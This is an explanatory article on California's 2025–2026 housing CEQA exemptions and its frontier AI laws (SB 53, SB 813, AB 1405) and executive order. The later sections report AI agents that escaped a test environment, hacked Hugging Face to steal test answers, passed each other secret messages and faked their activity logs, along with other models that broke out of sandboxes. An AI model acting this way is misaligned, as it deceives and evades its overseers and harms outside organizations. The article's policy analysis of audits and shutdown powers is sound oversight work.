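More than 100 environmental and community groups opposed SB 131. In a letter that CalMatters quoted, a coalition called it "the worst anti-environmental bill in California in recent memory". Their main concern was factories. Industrial land is often close to poor neighborhoods, and the groups feared that residents would learn about a polluting plant only after it was approved. Raquel Mason of the California Environmental Justice Alliance told senators that Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, has had 23 Superfund sites (places on the federal list for toxic cleanup), several linked to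 semiconductor manufacturing. Others objected to the loss of wildlife habitat. A group of legislators warned, in a letter on the California Senate website, that building without review on land critical to protected species could push declining species closer to extinction.

The national building trades unions opposed an early draft that set lower wages for housing construction than for other building work, while the Northern California carpenters' union supported it. The opposing unions dropped their objections once legislators removed the wage provision, according to *California Assembly Bill 130 (2025)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The United Auto Workers, whose members work in factories, continued to oppose the manufacturing exemption. Samuel Appel, the union's regional policy director, told CalMatters that the exemption was "a giveaway for corporations" and would expose workers to toxic chemicals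 at work and at home.

Native American tribes are in a stronger position under AB 130 than under SB 131. Infill projects still require the consultation described above, and a tribe that takes part can usually insist that the developer pay for a monitor whenever crews dig. A tribe that doesn't reply within 60 days loses its chance to consult. The manufacturing exemption in SB 131 has no consultation step, so a tribe with a sacred site under an industrial lot would have to rely on other laws.

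Housing advocates replied that CEQA often harms the environment by blocking homes near jobs and transit. Corey Smith of the Housing Action Coalition told Streetsblog California that people "too often misused" the law to stop infill and affordable housing. A family that can't find an apartment in Oakland may move to a new suburb, where it uses more land and drives farther. A CEQA review of the Oakland building would not include that harm. Wiener asked why opponents kept using CEQA against bike lanes and public transportation, and called the environmentalists' criticisms "melodramatic".

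This is a good argument for AB 130 but a weak one for the factory exemption. A chip plant in an industrial zone doesn't shorten anyone's commute, and it may use dangerous chemicals. Wiener argued for that exemption on economic grounds. Arizona, Texas and Ohio were winning chip plants, and he wanted the jobs in California. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, and the Bay Area Council, a business group, supported him, though much of the technology industry had fought his AI bill a year earlier.

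Neither law seems to have been popular with voters. In early June 2025, a Tulchin Research poll found 66% against AB 609 and 27% in favor, Streetsblog California reported. A later poll found that 64% opposed exempting advanced manufacturing, according to a press release from state Senator Catherine Blakespear's office, which was promoting her bill to narrow the exemption.

### Chip plants, data centers and the 2026 veto

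Legal Planet's *Of Pistachios and Water Features* (2025) showed that SB 131 takes its definition of advanced manufacturing from an older statute that lists "microelectronics and nanoelectronics, including semiconductors". The exemption therefore covers chip plants on exclusively industrial land away from protected areas. It probably doesn't cover data centers, because SB 131 never mentions them and the definition concerns the production of materials and products, whereas a data center stores and processes information.

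In October 2025, Newsom signed SB 158, which amended several sections of both laws, according to San Mateo County. The limit for builder's remedy projects fell from five acres to four that year. Changing the factory exemption took longer. More than 30 legislators had objected to its breadth, and legislative leaders promised to revisit it.

The result was Blakespear's SB 954. CalMatters reported that the bill would have denied the exemption to factories near homes or disadvantaged communities, limited it to the last step in making a product, and expressly excluded data centers from it. The bill gained urgency in May 2026, when a chemical tank overheated at the GKN Aerospace plant in Garden Grove and officials ordered 50,000 people to evacuate. Under SB 131, a company could build a similar plant without environmental review.

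To get the bill through, Blakespear halved a requirement for zero-emission backup power and, after Wicks raised concerns, dropped every provision on housing, including one that would have restored review for homes built on the habitat of protected species. Environmental groups accepted the compromise, but business groups did not. CMTA's *SB 954 Derails CEQA Streamlining, Threatens California’s Manufacturing Projects* (2026), a statement from the state's manufacturers' association, predicted that the conditions would make the exemption unusable.

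The Senate gave the bill its final approval by 28 votes to 10, and Blakespear said she was confident that Newsom would sign it. He vetoed it on September 18, 2026, refusing to restore environmental review for factories that might make AI companies' chips. CalMatters reported the veto under the headline *Newsom sides with industry, vetoes bill on factories near homes and schools* (2026). EnviroVoters (2026), an environmental campaign group, said the veto left Californians "exposed to industrial hazards" and promised to try again with the next governor. On the day of the veto, Newsom showed he was willing to look at stricter rules for AI companies by issuing the executive order that asked experts to consider a kill switch for frontier models.

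### Use of the exemptions so far

Developers were already using the infill exemption by June 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *California’s AB 130 shapes CEQA exemptions, faster pathways to infill housing* (2026). The law firm expected neighborhood fights to shift from environmental effects to whether a project qualifies. It gave no count of exempt projects, but one should eventually be possible because local governments must file a notice with the state for each exempt project they approve.

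Housing construction was still far behind the state's targets. California had told its cities and counties to plan for 2.5 million new homes by 2030. In August, Christopher (2026) reported in *Almost nowhere in California is building enough, according to the state* that only five of those cities and counties were on track. This is weak evidence against the exemptions, because the targets cover years before the laws existed and large buildings take years to finance and build. At the signing, Wiener had warned against expecting quick results, saying that the state's earlier laws on backyard apartments took about six years to produce large numbers of them.

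### Wiener and Wicks on AI

The two legislators behind the housing package have both written AI bills, though of different kinds. Wiener's, SB 1047 and SB 53, addressed catastrophic risks from frontier models, and he was working on SB 53 while defending SB 131. He apparently thinks cities should be able to approve apartments without a long study, but that companies should have to explain how they will keep powerful new models from causing mass casualties.

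Wicks has concentrated on helping people recognize AI-generated material. Her 2024 bill, AB 3211, would have required companies to mark synthetic images, video and audio. It passed the Assembly but never reached a final vote in the Senate. In October 2025 Newsom signed her AB 853, which will require large online platforms to show users the origin information embedded in a file. She also had some influence over SB 1047, because she chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee when Anthropic sent its requests there.

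## California, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another frontier AI bill by Scott Wiener. It uses the same training-compute threshold as the vetoed bill but requires much less of developers. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report the most serious incidents to the state. The law doesn't require them to hire an auditor or be able to shut a model down, and it doesn't prohibit them from releasing a dangerous model.

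### The expert group's report

SB 53 draws on the advice of the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer are its first two listed authors.

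Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked evidence. The experts answered, in effect, that AI companies hold most of the evidence and should share it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reprints long passages from the experts' report. In one, the experts recalled that tobacco companies knew smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI companies likewise know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so outsiders can't judge the risks well until the companies disclose what they know. The experts also asked policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

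Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, called disclosure rules "evidence-generating policy" in an interview with the San Francisco Public Press. On this view, limited evidence is a reason to pass a disclosure law, although Newsom had treated it as a reason to veto SB 1047.

SB 53 adopted almost all of the experts' advice on disclosure. They also proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them. The law does both, though very few incidents qualify. The experts favored whistleblower protections for contractors as well as employees, but the law leaves contractors out.

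SB 53 uses a revenue test, although the experts' report called thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable" because a small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done. The experts also wanted the state to be able to change its thresholds, and even what it measures, as the technology changed. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

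The biggest omission from SB 53 was outside checking. The experts summed up their approach as "trust but verify" and recommended independent assessments of companies' safety practices. A company covered by SB 53 must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its work.

### What the law requires

Few companies have to comply. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. The San Francisco Public Press named five companies that met both the compute and revenue tests: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

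As enacted, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer must cover in its safety framework. They include how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The state sets no minimum standard for any of them, but a company must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

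A company can rewrite its framework at any time without an agency's approval, even to drop a promise it finds inconvenient. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Smaller developers need to include little more than basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can include this information in the "system card" that many of them already publish with a new model.

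Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each type of redaction where they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted version, but SB 53 has no such provision.

Some of the most serious risks may appear before a company releases a new model, while its own engineers are using it. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from this internal use, normally every three months.

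Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

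Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of a leading model tomorrow, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt. Woodside told the San Francisco Public Press that thieves with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to civilization, said the theft itself should be "a huge, huge red flag". They are right about this gap, because an incident report is valuable mostly as an early warning, and the state would not get one in the case where it could do most with it.

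Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office may let developers satisfy these reporting rules by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is roughly as strict or stricter.

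SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the company's response.

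To be protected under SB 53, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that a danger exists, but nobody has to have been hurt. The San Francisco Public Press misread the statute when it concluded in a later article that the law generally protects people only after harm has occurred. Its criticism that few people qualify is sounder. SB 53 gives no new protection to an engineer outside the safety team who sees a catastrophic danger but no violation of any law. If the same engineer reports that the company has broken SB 53, California's older whistleblower law still applies.

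The law also revives SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford the machines that large companies use. This is the part of SB 53 closest to the abundance agenda, since the state would be building something. But the law only creates a 14-member group to plan the cluster, with a report due by January 1, 2027, and that provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

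### The maximum penalty and the missing audits

SB 53 as enacted sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and does not require audits. Some accounts give a maximum fine of $10 million or say that audits begin in 2030. Both provisions were in the bill during the summer of 2025, but legislators removed them in September.

Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and only large developers are liable for it. A company with revenue of $400 million that trained a frontier model would have to report a critical safety incident, but would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

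SB 53's $1 million fine is for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow a framework. The law has no penalty for causing a catastrophe as such. The San Francisco Public Press divided the fine by the 50 victims in the law's definition of a catastrophe and got $20,000 per life, which is misleading. SB 53 also leaves existing legal remedies alone, so victims' families could still sue a company for negligence and ask for far more than $20,000.

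### How SB 53 compares with SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Kept |
| Financial test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Replaced |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required of large developers | Kept, with less detail |
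| Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Required | No such duty | Dropped |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Relaxed |
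| Whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Employees who work on the gravest risks | Narrowed |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Cut |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Created | Not created | Dropped |
| Transparency report with each new model | Not required | Required | Added |
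| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | Required of large developers | Added |
| CalCompute plan | Included | Included, if the legislature funds it | Kept |

SB 1047's fines could have reached tens of millions of dollars for a large model, but only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for failing to publish a document even if nobody is hurt.

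### Who asked for the amendments

Wiener began 2025 with a smaller bill and expanded it on July 9 to follow the experts' report, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He stressed from the start that the bill would not make companies liable for harm their models caused, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted. So he had given up SB 1047's liability provisions before the late bargaining began.

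The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then toughened the bill. Citing the experts' advice, it added yearly outside audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. It also added the 24-hour deadline for imminent threats, according to its July analysis, *SB 53*.

Legislators weakened the bill as it left the Assembly's appropriations committee on August 29, and again on September 5. Besides dropping the audits and raising the revenue threshold, they lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. They made theft of model weights reportable only if it led to death or injury. They also let companies keep their internal risk assessments from the public and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

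Nobody has fully explained who asked for which change. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. He said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade group. When the newspaper asked about individual edits, Wiener's staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". The newspaper then requested legislative records and received letters to committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

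The link to industry lobbying is clearest in the whistleblower rules. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, another of the bill's sponsors, said companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the damage if too many people were protected and some revealed trade secrets or abused the protection. The final text gave the companies much of what they wanted.

OpenAI also got part of what it asked for. In August, OpenAI (2025) urged Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. The law lets developers follow a federal standard instead only for incident reports, and only if that standard is about as strict as California's. Signing the European code doesn't count.

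The source of the higher revenue threshold is less clear. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to any revenue test, arguing that the law should be based on a model's risk, not its developer's size. a16z had publicly favored revenue tests, and its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the final law had "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups. Start-up investors are therefore a more likely source of the change than the big trade groups, but this doesn't prove that a16z asked for it.

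The law also omits three changes the trade groups wanted: 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, more flexible incident deadlines, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that outsiders had substantially modified.

Newsom's influence on the bill is just as hard to isolate. In the Office of the Governor of California's press release on the signing, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". Unlike in 2024, the governor's office was involved while legislators could still change the text, and it may have asked for some of the cuts.

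### Where the companies stood

Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, was the first major developer to endorse SB 53. It told legislators that the bill would make practices Anthropic already followed a legal duty for everyone, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It argued that without such a law, companies might cut back their safety programs and disclosures to compete. The argument is sound, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which would have to change little.

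Meta had fought SB 1047 but called the new law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. It had also launched a political fund to resist AI regulation. Google took no public position. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that OpenAI never openly supported the bill, but after the signing welcomed the "critical path toward harmonization" with federal rules.

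OpenAI drew the most direct connection between AI regulation and the building agenda when it appealed to Newsom in August. It warned him against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation" and pointed out that the environmental law had made housing much harder to build. Newsom had signed his CEQA exemptions only six weeks earlier.

SB 53 has little in common with CEQA, because a developer doesn't have to wait for a state review before releasing a model. The developer can publish its transparency report on the day of the release, and rivals or neighbors can't sue to collect the fine. SB 1047 was slightly closer to CEQA because it would have prohibited some releases, though the developer would still have made the first judgment. Newsom signed SB 53 despite the warning.

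The trade groups were more hostile than many of the companies they represent. CCIA and Chamber of Progress asked Newsom to veto the bill. McCune of a16z objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI, which he thought would squeeze out start-ups, and he called for a federal standard. Still, SB 53 drew far less opposition than SB 1047 had in 2024. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organizations had registered against SB 1047. The Assembly committee listed nine opponents of SB 53, four of which would have dropped their objections in return for amendments. Its supporters included several labor organizations and the University of California.

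The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on September 12. The Senate gave final approval the next day, 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Newsom's reasons and the argument over the compromise

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the experts' report a "roadmap" for "ensuring we balance innovation with public safety". He noted that Congress had not acted, and he asked California's legislature to align the law with any future federal standards without lowering its "high bar". He did not mention housing or CEQA.

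Newsom also didn't repeat his warning about a false sense of security, although SB 53 puts its main duties on even fewer companies than SB 1047 would have. The burden on developers had changed, which suggests that it mattered more to him than the threshold.

Critics thought Wiener had given away too much. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that without audits the bill was "more 'trust' than 'verify'", because the state would depend on insiders to reveal when a company broke its promises. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had backed an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 would be "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed anything else on AI safety. The Assembly committee called the penalties "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

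The bill's supporters valued having a law at all. Gandhi called it "a notable win for California and the AI industry as a whole". Wiener described it to legislators as "very light touch" and argued that a disaster in an unregulated industry would bring a harsher reaction. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 took effect as law, and it turned voluntary safety frameworks into promises that the attorney general can enforce. Transformer also suggested that published frameworks could help in future lawsuits by showing judges and juries what counts as reasonable care in the industry. This could restore some of the liability that Wiener gave up.

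The sponsors were probably right to take the deal, since Newsom had already shown that he would veto a stronger bill, but that doesn't justify every cut. There is no public evidence that he would have vetoed SB 53 over audits starting in 2030 or a duty to report stolen model weights, and in 2026 he signed two bills on outside verification and auditing.

### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. By February, Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI oversight program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). But the case he was then pursuing concerned sexually explicit images made with xAI's chatbot, not catastrophic risk.

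The law's first serious test came that summer. During an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI disclosed the hack, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models.

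OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. He was clearly right about the three kinds of incident that require harm, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

It is less clear how the deception rule applies. Agents that fake their own logs look a lot like a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The law excuses deception only in a test designed to provoke it, and this was a test of hacking skill. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Its officials evidently thought it did not, though a reasonable official could have decided otherwise.

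Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. That is plausible, but the state would still have had to decide whether the hack demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so the same argument might have followed. The vetoed bill's audit requirement is a stronger point in its favor. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the hack, but limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to assess whether OpenAI was complying with the law, regardless of what the company preferred.

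Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered the criticism by saying that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

On August 21, OpenAI called for SB 53 to be updated to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behavior that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information. It was the first major AI company to seek changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A year after warning Newsom about a new CEQA, OpenAI called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety", Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen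 its AI safety laws*.

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than SB 53 and doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had to report the hack. The accusation of misleading the public overlaps with SB 53, which prohibits false statements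 about catastrophic risk.

The state's first summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are not due until January 2027. They will combine the reports and leave out names, so they may show how often companies report incidents but not which companies report them.

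## California, 2026: Newsom returns to measures he had vetoed

In September 2026, almost two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked his agencies how California could require several of that bill's measures, including outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Earlier that month he had signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws about the people and organizations that check AI systems. In November he published recommendations that went further than SB 1047 in some respects. They would require companies to accept audits, which are voluntary under SB 813, but they have no legal force unless the legislature passes them.

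### Escaped models and a resignation

During the summer, leading AI companies disclosed that their models had left test environments and broken into outside organizations' systems without being directed to. By November the governor's office spoke of dozens of such incidents. The best known, the attack on Hugging Face, exposed a gap in SB 53, because state officials had concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

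Public alarm grew in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. In a widely shared post on X, he accused AI companies of behaving irresponsibly while believing that AI threatened human existence, according to Wright (2026) in *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that Coxon had warned the technology could "kill all humans" and that former colleagues quickly agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a letter calling on companies to improve their models more slowly, and several other industry leaders endorsed it.

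In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 told Newsom that the harms it targeted were theoretical and that its rules would drive companies out of the state. By 2026, AI companies were reporting incidents themselves, and some of their leaders wanted to slow down. President Trump dismissed talk of a slowdown as a "conspiracy", Kuang reported. That made it easy for Newsom, whom many people expect to run for president, to contrast himself with Trump. He complained that Washington had done nothing even though "AI CEOs themselves are begging for regulation".

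The incidents explain Newsom's September order better than they explain the two laws he signed. He cited the Hugging Face attack by name when he announced the order. SB 813 and AB 1405 had been before the legislature since 2025, and he signed them on September 9, a few days before industry leaders backed Amodei's letter. He might well have signed both without the incidents.

### Two laws for auditors

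SB 813, by state Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a category of AI auditors called independent verification organizations, recognized by the state as expert in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the tests and measurements for doing so. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application rules, the approval criteria, and the procedures for suspending or removing an organization that does poor work. While drafting these, the agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

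Much of the law concerns the independence of verification organizations. An organization may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but may not agree to terms that tie any payment to the result. The agency must also consider whether the organization depends on the company for its operations or management. Each approved organization must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that bear on its independence.

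SB 813 provides for these qualified verifiers but does not require any company to hire one. McNerney's own press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary. He presented the law as carrying out a main recommendation of Newsom's first expert group, which had told the state to "trust but verify".

A company might still want an audit for legal protection. Suppose a hospital sues a developer in 2029, claiming that the developer's model damaged its computer systems. If an auditor had checked the model under a standard identified through SB 813, the court could consider the audit, but it would not settle the case. A developer that had refused every audit would not violate SB 813, but it would have less evidence to offer in its defense.

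An earlier version of the bill would have set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to approve the verifiers. The final law gives that work to the Government Operations Agency. Wiener had made a similar change in 2024, when he dropped a planned regulator from SB 1047. The Assembly passed the slimmer bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes with no votes against.

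AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, became law the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reports that it creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with California law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyzed the previous summer already included the register, and auditors would enroll with the Government Operations Agency. A provision for members of the public to report an auditor's misconduct was added soon after. The agency expected the program to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

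The two laws overlap but cover different work. Auditors registered under AB 1405 check a company's systems and controls against state law, while organizations approved under SB 813 must be able to judge how dangerous a model is, which is harder and has less settled methods. SB 1047 would have both regulated auditors and required developers to hire them. In September 2026 Newsom accepted the rules for auditors, but not yet the requirement to hire them.

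### What Newsom asked for on September 18

Nine days later, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, directing the Government Operations Agency to carry out SB 813 and AB 1405 faster than planned. He could do this without new legislation because the 2028 date in SB 813 is a deadline, so the agency can finish early.

The order also told the agency to consult the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, bring in outside experts and recommend changes to state law by November 16. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists four possible changes, and each has at least a partial counterpart in the bill he had vetoed:

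| Newsom's request in 2026 | Counterpart in SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Make frontier companies host a verification organization in their labs for regular audits and tests | An outside audit every year, but no permanent presence |
| Have the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified to a standard that a verification organization considers adequate | The yearly audit, which would have checked whether the company was complying with the law |
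| Move towards a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outsiders continually checking that it works | The ability to carry out a full shutdown |
| Treat loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack as critical safety incidents | A report within 72 hours, covering some cases in which a model acted on its own |

The 2026 requests are tougher on audits than SB 1047, because an auditor who works in the lab can watch tests as they happen, while one who visits once a year sees the records a company has kept. The press release also mentioned having outsiders write the companies' safety plans, which would have been a mistake if the same organizations then had to verify them. Five days later, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) described the proposal only as verification.

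Kuang called the order a "change of tune". It did change Newsom's policy, but it fits some of his reasons for the 2024 veto better than others. He had asked then for rules based on evidence of how AI was developing, and the summer's incidents provided a kind of evidence that did not exist in 2024. He also had not singled out the shutdown rule or the audits for criticism in his veto message. But he had warned that a law aimed at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. All four of his requests concerned frontier companies or frontier models, and he did not address that warning in his announcement.

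Newsom named four advisers on September 23. Jason Goldman worked on products at Google and Twitter and was the first White House Chief Digital Officer. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, studies AI alignment and new ways to design regulation. Alondra Nelson is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Goldman said the two hard questions are who verifies a company's claims and "whether a model can be reliably shut down".

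### What the November report recommends

The Government Operations Agency wrote the 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the four advisers and the Office of Emergency Services. Newsom released it on November 18 and promoted it as a blueprint for state legislation during a visit to Washington. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article in Lost Coast Outpost, lists many of the report's proposals.

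The report's most basic proposal is that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, with reference to national and international ones. SB 53 leaves each large developer to write its own safety rules. Even SB 1047 would have let each company write its own protocol, though it would also have required reasonable care and prohibited the most dangerous releases.

The report's proposal would also change which companies count as large. SB 53 defines them by revenue, so a company that has spent billions of dollars on research but sells little can avoid the main duties. Under the proposal, heavy investment in AI research and development would be enough to count as large, according to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party audits of frontier AI. Its statement appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions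 chosen by the governor's office.

Independent organizations would then test models and verify compliance during training, development and deployment. This would make SB 813's voluntary system compulsory. The state would license the verifiers and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence or technical expertise.

The obvious weakness is that auditors depend financially on the companies they audit. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on an audit's result, but an auditor who hopes for another contract can still feel that pressure. The report suggests that lawmakers consider having state officials assign auditors to companies. Charlie Bullock of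 LawAI, a legal research group, noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. That decision will probably affect the audits' independence more than the licensing rules will.

The report recommends expanding the kinds of incidents companies must report and cutting the ordinary deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter deadline would help only if the definition of a reportable incident also improved. It would have made no difference in the Hugging Face attack, because officials decided the attack was not reportable.

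The "kill switch" in the headlines is two proposals. The first would require developers of large AI systems to prepare a plan for containing a dangerous model, have outsiders verify the plan, and demonstrate that they could shut the model down. The second would let state officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if the company refused to act. SB 1047 contained a version of the first but not the second. Under that bill, the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an order, which could be too slow if a model were already attacking other computers. Bullock had expected this part of the report to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by its advice on how emergency powers should work. A shutdown order could not reach copies of a model that other people had already downloaded, so the power would be weakest against open models.

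The report also addresses several issues that SB 53 left unresolved. It proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and funding CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. Xavier Becerra, who won the November election to succeed Newsom, supported funding CalCompute during his campaign.

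### The power to cap AI research done by AI

The report's most novel recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If each new model can build a better one, capabilities might grow faster than people can test them, and engineers might no longer understand how the newest models work. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 limits this research. The closest existing rule, in SB 53, requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

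The report proposes that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. It also proposes giving the state a standby power to cap automated research once that research creates a material risk of catastrophe. This is milder than a ban, although Bullock joked that he had not expected to read that California was banning recursive self-improvement "on page six". Nobody would face a limit until the legislature had created the power and officials had found the danger serious enough to use it.

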